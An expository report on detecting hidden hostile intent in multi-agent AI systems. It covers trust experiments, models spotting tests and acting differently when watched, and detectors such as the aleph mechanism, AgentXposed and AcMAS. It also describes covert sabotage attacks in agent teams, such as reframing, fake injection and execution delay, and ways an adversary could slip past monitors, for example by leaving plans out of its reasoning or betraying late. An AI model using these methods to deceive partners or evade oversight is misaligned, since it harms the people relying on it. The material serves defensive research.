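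A tester could do something similar with trust by starting several copies of an agent in the same state, with the same task, partner and stake. The tester would tell a randomly chosen half that the partner trusts them and the other half that the partner doesn't. Because the assignment is random, any difference in cheating too large to be chance must come from what the tester told them. Ordinary records can't show this, because an agent's real trust score results from its past conduct and affects what work it gets.

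Suppose the agent cheats in 5% of trials when it believes the partner distrusts it and in 25% when it believes the partner trusts it. The usual formula for the number of trials needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of cheating. The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. For this agent, the formula gives 47 trials in each group. On average, the tester would see two or three cheats in the distrusted group and about twelve in the trusted one. A version of the formula that allows for such small counts gives 59.

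Smaller differences take many more trials to detect. To tell 5% from 10%, the tester needs 432 trials in each group. If a trusted agent betrays its partner in only one trial in a hundred, there is a 62% chance that 47 trials will contain no betrayal. The stake also has to be large enough to tempt the agent, or an adversary waiting for a better opportunity will not betray its partner during the test.

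Changing the displayed score should be enough to test an adaptive adversary, but a belief-modelling one may notice that the new score doesn't match its history. If it has served a partner perfectly fifty times and suddenly sees a score of 0.4, it has good reason to suspect a test. The tester would have to change the history instead, for example by letting some copies of the adversary find out that a witness has complained to the partner.

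Changing one thing can also give the agent other information. In one of Ward and colleagues' trials, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had been trying to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the mention made it put more weight on avoiding harm. A low trust score could have a similar side effect if it made an agent think someone was checking its work.

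### If the agent recognises the test

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked twelve language models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These scores measure how well the models can recognise a test when asked, not how often they do so unprompted. Their written reasoning doesn't reliably show this either, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

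A model can behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from voicing suspicion that it was being tested. In some cases, this made the model more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. But according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the effect of recognizing a test has varied in size and direction between models, and one study found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

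Suppose the agent in the trust test recognises half the trials in the trusted group as tests, and in those cheats only 5% of the time, as it does when distrusted. Its overall cheating rate in that group falls from 25% to 15%. With 47 trials per group, the chance of detecting the difference between the groups drops from 80% to about 37%, and restoring the 80% chance requires 138 trials per group. If the agent recognises 80% of the trusted trials, that requires 635 per group. If it recognises all of them, it cheats at the same rate in both groups, so no number of trials can reveal a difference.

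Failing to find a difference is therefore weak evidence when an agent is good at spotting tests. Finding one is stronger evidence, but not proof, since an agent may also misbehave because it has realised that nothing in the simulation is real.

A platform could run the test during normal operation by showing each agent its own score with a small random error added. Agents would have no staged scene to recognise, although an agent might notice that its partners' behaviour didn't fit the score it saw. However, any betrayal the platform provoked would have a real victim.

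### An honest agent that wants a good reputation

The seller that values both trust and its customers' satisfaction intends to be trusted, and so does an adversary, so a detector that treated this intention as a warning sign would flag them both. But the seller would still ship if its reputation were secure whatever it did, because shipping would be worth 12 to it and not shipping would be worth 10.

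If a test guaranteed its reputation, the seller that cares only about trust would stop shipping, even if it had never planned to cheat anyone. Trust is worth 10 to this seller because customers come back, but it may be worth 10 to an adversary because of a theft it has planned. Both would behave the same way in that test, so the tester has to change what they can do with trust. If the platform held all payments until the goods arrived, theft would become impossible. The seller would still work for repeat business, but the adversary would lose its reason to ship.

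A trader that is honest only because its reputation is worth 10 would presumably cheat for a large enough sum. It differs from the adversary mainly in not having planned to, so the distinction between them isn't sharp.

The trust test can also mislead if an honest agent works harder when it thinks its reputation is in danger. If the agent makes mistakes in 5% of jobs when its score is low and 25% when its score is high, the test would show the same difference as it did for the cheat.

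### An agent that is careless when stakes are high

An agent might send small payments correctly but rush large ones, sending 20% of them to the wrong account. If it checked the details, it would misdirect only 2%. Its record would look much like that of an agent that deliberately cheats on large deals.

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, propose a way to separate intentional harm from negligence and accident. They compare what the agent did with the policies that would have made the event most and least likely:

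intention quotient = (P(agent) − P(min)) / (P(max) − P(min))

The difference in the denominator is the agent's scope of agency. If it is small, the agent had too little influence for its conduct to reveal much about its intent. The careless agent could have misdirected anywhere from 2% to 100% of the large payments. Its quotient is 18/98, or about 0.18, which suggests that it wasn't trying to misdirect them. An agent that diverted every large payment would score 1.

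An adversary that diverted one large payment in five would also score 0.18. When the evidence is unclear, Cano Córdoba and colleagues examine similar scenarios with some detail changed. For a car that hit a pedestrian, they ask what it would have done if it had been going more slowly or the pedestrian had been visible earlier. For the payments, a tester could change who owns the receiving account. A careless agent should make its mistakes regardless of who benefits. If ten misdirected payments could each equally well have gone to a stranger or the agent's owner, the chance of all ten reaching the owner is about one in a thousand. An adversary could hide this pattern by sending some payments to strangers, but each would cost it money.

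The agent can still be to blame even if it had no bad intent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warnings and kills a patient with a heart condition. They judge him by the risk he would have seen had he read the warnings, rather than the risk he believed he was taking. They define the degree of blame as the increase in the probability of the bad outcome compared with a better action, reduced if the better action would have been burdensome. For the careless agent, the increase is 0.18, and the reduction is small if checking an account number takes little effort.

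### What a joined record gives away

Several of these observations would require organisations to share records that reveal who they deal with, how often and for how much. Legal and privacy rules already make it hard to share logs in full, as Ko and colleagues noted. An agent's reasoning text may also contain its owner's secrets, and a company is unlikely to show a rival the activations of a model that handles its contracts.

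A joined record also shows who trusts whom, which an adversary would want to know. An agent that gained access to it could choose its victims without asking questions that might raise suspicion.

Firms could share less by reporting only how many small and large deals with each agent went well or badly. Those counts are enough to find the agent that cheated in eight of ten large deals, and cryptographic methods can add them up without revealing any single firm's figures. But the totals don't show which messages the agent had read before each deal or which partners it chose to cheat. Firms could keep those details private and release them only for an agent whose totals looked suspicious. That would protect the privacy of most honest agents and their customers, but it would not catch an adversary that had yet to betray anyone, because its totals would look like everyone else's.

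## Detectors of hidden intent and their results

Counting good and bad deals can't expose an adversary that hasn't betrayed anyone yet, so researchers have built detectors that look for other signs. Each one predicts how a trustworthy agent would behave, write or process information, and flags any agent that departs far enough from that prediction.

### The aleph mechanism

In the ultimatum game, the receiver mistook the deceiver for a sender that made random offers, because no other explanation it had considered fitted the generous opening. Alon and colleagues gave this receiver an "aleph mechanism" for noticing when every explanation it has considered no longer fits. In every round, the receiver applies two tests to each kind of sender it can imagine.

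The *typicality test* checks whether that kind of sender would plausibly have behaved this way. If a sender's choices don't depend on earlier rounds, the receiver can compare how often each action has occurred with how often it should have:

|observed frequency − predicted probability| ≤ δ × predicted probability

Here δ sets how much deviation the receiver tolerates. Frequencies aren't enough for a sender that reacts to refusals, so the receiver simulates many games against that kind of sender and compresses each series of offers with gzip, a file-compression program. Repetitive series shrink more than varied ones, so a sender fails if its real offers shrink much more or much less than the simulated ones.

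The *reward test* compares the receiver's total earnings so far with its earnings in simulated games against that kind of sender. The sender passes if the real total lies between two limits, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles of the simulated totals. The sender therefore fails even if the total is unexpectedly high, although a designer could remove the upper limit.

The receiver permanently rules out any kind of sender that fails either test in any round. Once it has ruled out every kind, it stops acting on its beliefs and switches to a defensive policy. In the ultimatum game, it refuses all further offers, so neither player earns anything more.

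If the deceiver offers 0.4 in the first round and 0.1 in each of the other eleven, a receiver that accepts every offer has 0.6 after three rounds. A random sender would leave it with that little in only about 6% of games. The lower limit is the 10th percentile, so the deceiver no longer looks random in the third round. To stay within the limit until the end, it would have to give the receiver about 4.6 units in total instead of 1.5.

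### Results in the two games

In the simulations, the deceiver knew exactly how the detector worked. It still pretended to be random, but it had to vary its offers and give more away. With one pair of settings, the ratio of its earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. The deceiver kept pretending only while this was profitable. When passing the tests would have required offers it didn't want to make, it let the detector fire, which ended the cooperation.

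A fairer split did not always leave the receiver better off. Against a sender that wanted to keep at least 0.1 of each unit, some settings hardly changed the receiver's earnings, while others cut them by more than half. A sender that wanted to keep at least 0.5 took part only when the tests were lenient. Alon and colleagues regard its refusal to take part under stricter tests as successful deterrence, but the receiver then earns nothing.

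Strict tests also flagged senders that really were random. With limits at the 10th and 90th percentiles, a random sender has about a 20% chance of falling outside them in any given round. Because one failure rules it out for good, the chance of a false alarm grows as the game goes on. In the simulations, the strictest settings made the receiver reject random senders and lose most of what it could have earned. No settings worked best against all three senders.

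In the zero-sum game, Alon and colleagues gave the detector to the row player, which bluffs about which payoff table is in use. A column player that reasoned more deeply had recognized the bluff and was winning 2 points a round. The players didn't learn their payoffs until the end, so the row player had to rely on the typicality test. When it noticed choices that didn't fit its model of the column player, it switched to the row with the best worst-case payoff, which is also the row an honest player would choose. The column player's best response was then a column that gave both players zero, which ended the exploitation.

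A deeper adversary can model the detector as well as the victim. Alon and colleagues concede that such an adversary can predict exactly when the detector will fire, and plan around it, if it knows its victim well enough. They argue that the detector still limits what the adversary can gain, because it must give up some gain in every round to pass the tests. But the threat of refusing all future offers deters less near the end of the game. A deceiver could pass every test for eleven rounds and make its worst offer in the twelfth. In this game it would gain less than one unit, but an adversary could gain far more in a setting where it can wait for a single large betrayal.

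The mechanism detects only that the other agent isn't one of the kinds the observer expected. An honest agent of an unfamiliar kind also fits that description, so a detection doesn't show that anyone meant to deceive. An unusually generous partner can trigger the mechanism, and so can an observer's misjudgment of how erratically others choose. Alon and colleagues compare this overreaction to paranoia.

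### Checking messages against actions

An observer can make more precise predictions if it knows how honest agents decide. Piazza and Behzadan (2023), in *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*, used this idea to protect a team of agents that share messages to cover as much of a grid as possible. Earlier work had shown that a self-interested agent on such a team can learn to send messages that make the others perform worse.

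In one defence, each agent works out what it would have said in another agent's place if it were cooperating, and whether that agent's actions fit that message. All agents start with full trust in each other. After every step, each agent compares the others' actions with their previous messages and updates its trust in them. If an agent's actions don't match its messages, those messages shouldn't influence the others' decisions.

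This requires no extra training, but the observer must know how cooperative agents choose their actions, either because they all follow the same policy or because the observer has secure access to the others' policies. Agents from rival firms would rarely meet that condition.

Piazza and Behzadan tested the theory-of-mind defence on a team of one self-interested and three cooperative agents, and compared it with a filter that had learned what cooperative messages normally look like. The filter became ineffective after the cooperative agents had trained alongside the self-interested one and adapted their messages. The theory-of-mind defence worked as well as before because it doesn't depend on messages looking familiar.

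A defence of this kind can make two mistakes, trusting an adversary or distrusting a cooperator. Piazza and Behzadan counted both and describe their defence as prone to distrust by design. This is understandable, because cooperators can have good reasons to depart from what they announced, such as another agent reaching a square first. If a cooperator did so in 5% of its steps, there would be a 92% chance of it happening at least once in 50 steps. A rule that reacts quickly to broken announcements will therefore flag many honest agents.

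The self-interested agent in the test learned its policy without this defence, and the policy then stayed fixed, so the agent could not learn to keep its word. An adversary that did learn this would remain trusted. For example, it could truthfully announce that it was heading for the largest unexplored area and keep that area for itself.

### Four ways to hide an attack

Attackers in groups of language-model agents often reveal themselves by insisting on a wrong answer. In *Who's the Mole?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) designed four attacks that look more like ordinary but unhelpful teamwork.

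- *Suboptimal fixation*: the attacker keeps recommending a defensible but inferior solution, such as code with so many safety checks that it becomes hard to maintain.
- *Reframing misalignment*: it gradually steers the discussion towards a different question, and the team answers that one instead.
- *Fake injection*: it presents an invention as common knowledge, such as a software library that doesn't exist.
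- *Execution delay*: it raises so many minor concerns that the work takes longer and costs more, even if the answer is still right.

They put one attacker into teams of agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, and gave the teams 100 questions from each of six sets. In decentralised teams, the agents discussed each question as equals and voted. In centralised teams, a coordinator divided up the work and collected the results. In layered teams, work passed from an analyst to specialists and then to a checker. The table shows the percentage of programming tasks the teams solved in HumanEval, one of the six sets.

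| Attack | Decentralised | Centralised | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 72 | 76 |
| Suboptimal fixation | 74 | 67 | 72 |
| Fake injection | 55 | 61 | 66 |
| Reframing misalignment | 51 | 56 | 62 |
| Execution delay | 77 | 70 | 73 |

Reframing did the most damage on the programming tasks, probably because a program that solves a slightly different problem is wrong. On multiple-choice MMLU questions, suboptimal fixation was the most harmful, reducing the accuracy of decentralised teams from 85% to 73%. When the teams wrote biographies, fake injection reduced accuracy from 70% to 45%.

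Layered teams lost less accuracy than decentralised ones on the programming tasks, but not in every test. In Xie and colleagues' results, the layered teams' accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 94% to 69% under reframing, although the researchers write that these teams stayed accurate under every attack.

Execution delay hardly affected accuracy but increased costs. On the MMLU questions, decentralised teams used about 68% more tokens, the pieces of text that language models process. Providers usually charge by the token, so a customer could pay much more without seeing a wrong answer.

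Enlarging the decentralised team from three agents to six didn't protect it from reframing, and its accuracy on the programming tasks fell from 56% to 31%. Abedini and colleagues had found that larger groups generally resisted attackers better, but their attacker defended a wrong answer to a fixed question. When a reframing attack changes the question, additional honest agents may help to answer the wrong one. However, larger teams may also do worse at programming without an attacker, which could explain part of the fall.

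### AgentXposed

Xie and colleagues also built a detector, AgentXposed, which looks for changes in an agent's apparent personality. A language model first scores each agent from 1 to 10 on the six HEXACO traits, based on the agent's role description and early messages. HEXACO is a model of human personality that treats honesty and humility as one trait.

The detector updates these scores as the agents work and measures how far each has moved from its starting value:

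drift = |current score − initial score|

An average drift above 1 triggers questioning that draws on the Reid technique, a police interrogation method. The questions become more specific as the agents reply, and the answers change the trait scores again. The final verdict depends on the size of the drift. The detector doesn't need access to hidden instructions or a model's internal workings.

Xie and colleagues tested the detector on records of the MMLU discussions. In each cell of the table, the first figure is precision, the percentage of flagged agents that were attackers, and the second is recall, the percentage of attackers that the detector flagged.

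| Attack | Layered | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal fixation | 84 / 78 | 81 / 75 | 82 / 74 |
| Reframing misalignment | 79 / 70 | 77 / 69 | 78 / 66 |
| Fake injection | 79 / 68 | 77 / 66 | 78 / 68 |
| Execution delay | 78 / 64 | 75 / 60 | 76 / 56 |

The detector therefore missed about a fifth to two-fifths of the attackers. It did much better against two attackers that made no effort to hide: one that confidently stated invented facts and one with an openly manipulative personality. On a measure that combines precision and recall, it scored above 89 out of 100 for both in centralised teams, compared with 67 to 78 for the hidden attacks.

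HEXACO worked better than two other personality models, the Big Five and the Myers-Briggs types. Xie and colleagues chose it for its honesty trait, which psychologists have linked to deceptive and exploitative behaviour in people. It is less clear what a score on this trait measures in a language model, because a model can write in a modest and candid style while following harmful instructions.

Detection may also have been easier in the test than in real use. Multiple-choice questions have one correct answer, so persistent bad advice stands out. The results don't show how well the detector would recognise reframing in a programming team, where that attack did the most harm.

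### Does drift reveal intent?

Drift measures changes in conduct, so it may miss an adversary who intended harm from the start. If Jia Tan had planned to plant the XZ Utils backdoor all along, a personality profile would presumably have stayed stable until the plan was nearly complete.

If an agent is deceptive from the start, its first messages make deception part of its baseline. Drift appears when a frank agent becomes evasive about a customer's private data, but not when an agent's honesty score starts at 4 and stays there. The attackers in Xie and colleagues' experiments had their harmful instructions from the beginning, so the detector must have relied partly on evidence other than drift. The role description gives it a standard that doesn't depend on the baseline, and it also compares agents with one another and questions them.

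Averaging drift across the six traits can hide an important change. If an agent's honesty score falls from 8 to 3 and its other scores stay the same, its average drift is only 0.83, too little to trigger questioning. An agent that becomes slightly more formal, cautious and reserved could exceed the threshold if all six scores moved by a little over 1.

Honest agents also change their behaviour when they take on a new role or discover a mistake. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that fixed roles made detection easier in their experiments and that real systems would need a more flexible baseline.

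Questioning an agent can help reveal hidden intent if the agent contradicts itself. However, Shkolnikov found that models can invent accounts of their own choices, so an honest agent under pressure might invent a suspicious motive. An adversary that models the questioner's beliefs could also work out which answers would be reassuring.

### Comparing activations

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, look for abnormal activations instead of abnormal text. Their detector, AcMAS, records the activations in the last layer of an agent's language model as it finishes each reply. These numbers form a vector, which we can think of as an arrow pointing in some direction. The detector averages the directions from known harmless runs to get a normal one, and then calculates

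divergence = 1 − cosine of the angle between the current and normal directions

The detector flags an agent if the divergence exceeds 0.12, which corresponds to an angle of about 28 degrees.

They tested this on agents that an attacker had compromised through misleading text, false tool results or false memories. Some teams worked in fixed rounds, as G-Safeguard and BlindGuard assume, while in others each agent started whenever it had a task. The table shows averages over five sets of tasks.

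| Detector | Compromised agents caught, rounds | Honest agents flagged, rounds | Compromised agents caught, no rounds | Honest agents flagged, no rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcMAS | 94% | 5% | 93% | 6% |
| G-Safeguard | 80% | 23% | 51% | 48% |
| BlindGuard | 61% | 33% | 39% | 55% |

AcMAS evaluates each agent separately, so the timing of other agents' actions hardly affects it. When agents did not act in rounds, G-Safeguard was barely more likely to flag a compromised agent than an honest one, and BlindGuard was more likely to flag the honest one.

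These results show that AcMAS can detect certain kinds of compromise, but they don't show that it can detect intent. An agent that repeats a false date from its memory believes what it says, at least in the ordinary sense. In Xu and colleagues' example of a memory attack, the compromised agents were also told to convince the others, while the honest agents were told only to work out the answer together. The different instructions may therefore explain part of the difference in activations.

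A detector can also mistake unfamiliar work for an attack. When Xu and colleagues built the normal direction from common-sense questions and then switched to tasks that used tools, the detector flagged every honest agent. It still flagged all of them after 100 harmless examples of the new tasks were added to the original 100. With 300 new examples, the false alarm rate fell to 7%. An operator who knows the tasks have changed can instead discard the old examples and rebuild the direction from only 50 to 100 new ones.

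AcMAS has the same problem as AgentXposed with an adversary that was hostile from the start. If the supposedly harmless runs came from an agent already pursuing a hidden goal, its usual activations would help define what counts as normal. Xu and colleagues also leave open how the detector would handle an attacker that shifts its activations gradually. In teams that work in rounds, the detector keeps updating the normal direction using agents it hasn't flagged, so such an attacker might move that direction towards its own activations.

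The detector needs access to a model's activations, which an operator has if it runs a model whose weights are available to download. Customers of a commercial model usually see only its text. The detector also needs a separate normal direction for each model, and Xu and colleagues tested only teams in which every agent used the same model. If the agents belong to different organisations, each owner would have to run the detector and report the results honestly, which a hostile owner has no reason to do.

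### How far to rely on reasoning text

Reasoning text is easier to interpret than activations, and developers check it for signs of deception. But a model can act on considerations it never writes down, and the safety reports developers published in 2026 generally treat reasoning text as useful but incomplete evidence.

How much we learn from finding no harmful plan depends on how often agents that are about to break a promise write one down. In some of the games in *When Agents Lie*, they did so more than 90% of the time. If the rate is 90% and the reader never misses or misinterprets a written plan, finding none cuts the odds that the agent is about to break its promise to a tenth of what they were. In another game the rate was 4.5%, which under the same assumption would lower the odds by less than a twentieth. In a new situation, the reader usually won't know which rate is closer to the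 truth.

A model's written reasoning may also become weaker evidence of its intent once others act on it. A model trained not to write down harmful plans may learn to omit them from its reasoning but still carry them out. An adversary that knows others read its reasoning can use it to influence their beliefs, just as it uses its messages.

### When most suspects are innocent

Even an accurate detector will mostly flag honest agents if malicious ones are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 agents are malicious, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the honest ones. It flags 90 of the 100 malicious agents and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 90 of the 585 flagged agents, or about 15%, are malicious.

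Good test results can be misleading because a detector's precision falls when attackers are rarer. AgentXposed had a precision of 84% and a recall of 78% against suboptimal fixation in layered teams. If each team contained one attacker and three honest agents, the detector wrongly flagged about 5% of the honest ones. On a platform where 1% of agents were attackers, the same detector would have a precision of about 14%. AcMAS, which had a higher recall, would have a precision of about 16%.

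A second test can clear most of the honest agents that were wrongly flagged. If another detector with the same accuracy checks the 585 flagged agents, it will flag 81 of the malicious ones and about 25 of the honest ones, so about 77% of the agents that fail both tests will be malicious. This assumes that the two detectors make mistakes independently, but an honest agent with an unusual writing style might fail both for the same reason.

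Repeating a test without requiring confirmation makes it more likely that an honest agent will be flagged at least once. If an honest agent has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each week, it has a 93% chance of at least one within a year. A system that permanently excludes agents after a single alarm would eventually lose most of its honest members.

### What wrongful suspicion does to cooperation

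If the operator in the example removed every agent the detector flagged, it would lose 5.5 honest agents for every malicious one it removed. That would be worthwhile only if the average malicious agent did more than 5.5 times as much harm as the average honest agent did good. Removing every flagged agent might make sense if the agents can move large sums of money, but not if they only suggest restaurants.

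Removing an agent can also leave its team without a member it needs. Xie and colleagues removed the agents that their detector flagged in teams under a suboptimal fixation attack. This improved accuracy by about 10 percentage points in several settings, but reduced it on programming tasks in all three kinds of team. They suggest that those teams needed the extra member. A milder response, in which the system posed as the client and reminded the suspect of its task, improved accuracy on these tasks by 2 to 4 points. An honest agent would lose little from such a reminder, but an adversary could pretend to cooperate again.

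Xu and colleagues tried to correct flagged agents by moving their activations back towards the normal direction. On common-sense questions, attacks reduced accuracy from 98.9% to 16.1%, and this correction restored it to 98.6%. With G-Safeguard, which isolates suspected agents, accuracy was 78.9%. The correction probably worked so well because the language model could already answer most of the questions on its own. It couldn't restore a private fact, such as a warehouse's stock level, if the agent had never received the correct figure.

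Suspicion can also spread between honest agents. Suppose two agents both use the aleph mechanism, and one wrongly concludes that the other is outside its models and begins to refuse every offer. The other may find these refusals just as hard to explain and switch to its own defensive policy. Neither can restore a possibility it has ruled out, so a single false alarm could end their cooperation for good. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of confidence, which would let an agent respond to a small mismatch with some caution instead of a permanent refusal.

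An adversary could also cause a false alarm on purpose. In a system like Piazza and Behzadan's, the adversary could rush to a square that a cooperator had just said it would explore. The cooperator would then have to go elsewhere, and its teammates might stop listening to it because it seemed to have broken its word.

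## Defences that do not depend on knowing intent

Detectors wrongly flag honest agents partly because they have to infer motives from limited evidence. A platform can avoid having to infer motives by limiting what it entrusts to each agent, so that a dishonest agent can do little damage.

A customer loses the same 100 whether the seller planned the theft for a year or typed the wrong account number, and a limit on losses covers both cases. The limit can be public, because even an adversary that predicts every observer perfectly can't take more than the limit allows.

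*An Architectural Approach to Combining Trust and Reputation*, by Hazard and Singh, distinguishes what an agent can do from what it chooses to do. Past records help in judging its abilities, but influencing its choices takes penalties. In one example, a buyer picks between two sellers who both claim to refurbish used laptops. Picking the better seller is worth $40 to the buyer if both do the work and $100 if neither does. Having the chosen seller do the work is worth $270 on average. This buyer therefore gains more from giving sellers a reason to do the work than from picking the better one.

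*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* presents a protocol that limits the damage each malicious or incompetent user can do. The worst-case loss per user doesn't depend on the number of users, and it grows more slowly than the number of interactions. If it grew with the square root of the number of interactions, for example, a hundred times as many interactions would cause only ten times the loss.

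### When betrayal doesn't pay

Suppose an agent posts a bond, which it gets back if it leaves with a clean record and forfeits if it betrays anyone. A betrayal also ends its honest business. Betrayal then doesn't pay if

gain ≤ bond + δ × profit / (1 − δ)

The gain is what the agent would earn by betraying, beyond its honest profit for that round. The discount factor δ is the present value of one unit of profit in the next round. If honest profit is 1 per round and δ is 0.9, the next round is worth 0.9, the one after that 0.81, and all future rounds together 9. A bond of 5 therefore deters only some agents from betrayals that gain up to 14.

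| Agent | What it loses by betraying | Largest gain the penalty deters |
|---|---|---|
| Plans to stay | Bond and future business | 14 |
| Is about to leave | Bond | 5 |
| Can return at once under a free new name | Bond | 5 |
| Wants to do harm for its own sake | Nothing it cares about | None |

Only a cap on the possible damage works against the last of these agents. The platform usually can't tell which kind of agent it is dealing with, so relying on the bond is safer than relying on the agent's desire for future business.

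The bond also has to cover everything the agent could gain at once. If the agent serves 20 customers in the same round and could gain 2 by cheating each of them, it could gain 40 in total, so a bond of 14 would be too small, even though it is more than enough to deter any single theft.

Somebody has to decide when an agent forfeits its bond. If a complaint is enough, a false accuser can make an honest agent lose 5. False identities cause another problem. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (Chitra, Penna and Schneider, 2025) studies it in blockchain networks whose members pledge money as security for several services. An attacker can split its pledge among several identities, then either attack with some and keep the others out, presumably to protect the rest of its money, or attack with several at once. Chitra and colleagues prove that no single forfeiture rule prevents both.

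### Escrow and limits on stakes

In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's payment until the goods arrive. A seller that ships nothing earns nothing, so escrow works even against a seller that is about to leave the market. But someone still has to establish whether the goods arrived, and a dishonest buyer may deny it. Escrow also can't protect anything an agent can't give back, such as a secret it has read. Nor does it stop cheats from profiting through new accounts, as they still did in Kerr and Cohen's market under the escrow-based system.

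A cap on how much an agent may handle each day limits how much it can take before anyone notices. If the cap is 50 units a day and losses are discovered within 14 days, the agent can take at most 700 units, even if it intends only harm. With ten accounts it can take 7,000, so how well the cap works depends on how easily an agent can get more accounts.

The cap also restricts honest agents, who can't accept a job worth 500. Splitting the job into ten stages, with payment after each, keeps the exposure at 50. This works for a job that can be divided, such as a long translation, but not for a flight.

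A platform could instead let the limit rise with an agent's record, for instance to a tenth of the value of its past honest trade. This goes further than weighting feedback by transaction value, because it also restricts the size of the next deal. An adversary would have to deliver goods worth 1,000 before it could steal 100, unless it faked that record by trading with its own false identities. If the platform charges 2% on every trade, faking 1,000 of trade costs 20, so the theft is still profitable. Preventing this would require a fee of at least 10%, which honest traders would also have to pay.

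Ko and colleagues suggest giving highly trusted agents priority in passing on messages, or even temporary leadership of a team. That gives agents a reason to behave well, but it also makes trust more valuable to an adversary.

### Checks at random times

The deterrence condition assumes that every betrayal comes to light. If the platform checks only a random share q of the jobs, and nothing else exposes a betrayal, the condition becomes

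gain ≤ q × (bond + value of future business)

If the platform checks a fifth of jobs, as in Abedini and colleagues' trust system, the largest gain the penalty deters falls from 14 to 2.8. To deter gains of up to 14 again, the platform would have to raise the bond from 5 to 61. The checks must be unpredictable, since an agent that knew which jobs the platform would check could cheat on the others.

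Large bonds are hard on honest agents that make mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 2% of its jobs wrong and the platform treats every mistake it finds as a betrayal. If the platform checks a fifth of jobs, the agent loses its bond of 61 about once in 250 jobs. This costs the agent roughly a quarter of its profit, even if the platform lets it stay.

The platform could keep the bond at 5 and check risky jobs more often. With a total penalty of 14, it needs to check 10% of the jobs on which an agent could gain 1.4, half of those on which it could gain 7, and all of those on which it could gain 14. If an agent could gain more than 14, even certain detection afterwards isn't enough to deter it, so the platform has to check the work before it takes effect.

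People can check an agent's work without knowing its intent. The maintainer who rejected Mythos 5's code read it first. For XZ Utils, comparing the packaged releases with the public source code could have revealed the difference between them, whatever anyone thought of Jia Tan. The comparison would have taken some care because release packages often contain generated files that aren't in the source. A firm whose agent makes nightly backups can occasionally restore one at random to check that it works.

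### What newcomers pay

Punishing an agent through its reputation works only if the agent can't switch to a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analysed a game in which agents meet in random pairs. Two agents that cooperate earn 1 each, and two that cheat earn nothing. If only one cheats, it earns 2 and its partner loses 1. Everyone can see the record attached to each name, and in every round some agents leave and newcomers replace them.

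Agents with permanent names can sustain almost complete cooperation by punishing each cheater in the following round. When agents can change names freely, a cheater can return as a newcomer, so established agents have to treat newcomers badly enough to make starting again unattractive. In Friedman and Resnick's solution, newcomers cooperate with established agents, which sometimes cheat them.

If a tenth of the agents leave each round, then by the formula established agents cheat newcomers about 58% of the time. Each agent loses about half a unit of the 10 it would have earned over its lifetime under full cooperation, so the community loses about 5% of the possible benefit. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does substantially better in a large population where agents occasionally make mistakes. Starting newcomers on small stakes is less efficient than dues in their model,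 because it wastes value that dues would transfer to other agents.

A loss of 5% could matter more for software agents created for a single job. Each one is a newcomer, so it would bear the penalty placed on newcomers unless its reputation belonged to its owner.

Entry fees also make new names costly, but they affect rich and poor agents differently. Suppose that money matters a hundred times less to rich agents than to poor ones, and that a tenth of agents still leave each round. The fee must be at least 111 to stop a rich agent from cheating for an extra 1 and then registering again. A poor agent can expect to earn only 10 in its lifetime, so it won't join. Some sites make people pass a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, but a platform for software agents can hardly use one.

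Friedman and Resnick prefer an identifier that each person can get only once per community. An issuer checks the applicant's real identity but never learns which pseudonym the applicant will use. They compare this to the applicant writing the pseudonym on a letter and sealing it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper. The issuer signs the outside of the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter. In software, the applicant disguises a new cryptographic key by multiplying it by a random number, then removes the disguise after the issuer signs it. The issuer could still guess an applicant's pseudonym by watching for a new name just after an application, so applicants should wait a random time before using theirs.

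For AI agents, the identifier would have to belong to the owner, because an owner can run any number of copies of an agent. An owner could still borrow other people's identities. Relying on a central issuer also has risks. Hoffman and colleagues note that, in reputation systems, an attack on a central authority can do more damage than an attack on a distributed system.

A permanent name also stops restraining an agent that is about to leave. Friedman and Resnick mention work by Tadelis in which agents can sell their names when they leave, which gives them a reason to maintain good reputations. But an adversary could then buy a good reputation instead of earning one.

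### Reputation rules that resist false identities

Even if nobody verifies identities, the way a system calculates reputation can limit what false identities achieve. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) report in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that Cheng and Friedman showed in 2005 that symmetric rules cannot do this. As Traupman explains, a rule is symmetric if swapping the members' names doesn't change the scores. An attacker can exploit this by building a replica of the whole community out of false identities, because the rule must give the copy of the most respected member the same score as the original. Pooling everyone's ratings with the beta formula is symmetric if all witnesses count equally.

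Cheng and Friedman also gave conditions under which asymmetric rules resist false identities. One such rule uses *maximum flow* to score agents from a particular observer's point of view. We can picture past dealings as pipes, each as wide as the amount of good work done. An agent's score is the amount of water that could flow to it from the observer. Suppose Alice is connected to Ben by a pipe of width 10, and the attacker's only pipe is one of width 4 earned from Ben. However many false identities praise one another, none of them can receive more than 4 from Alice, because all the water must pass through that pipe. Post, Shah and Mislove used a method of this kind in Bazaar, a reputation system for online marketplaces that builds its network from past successful purchases.

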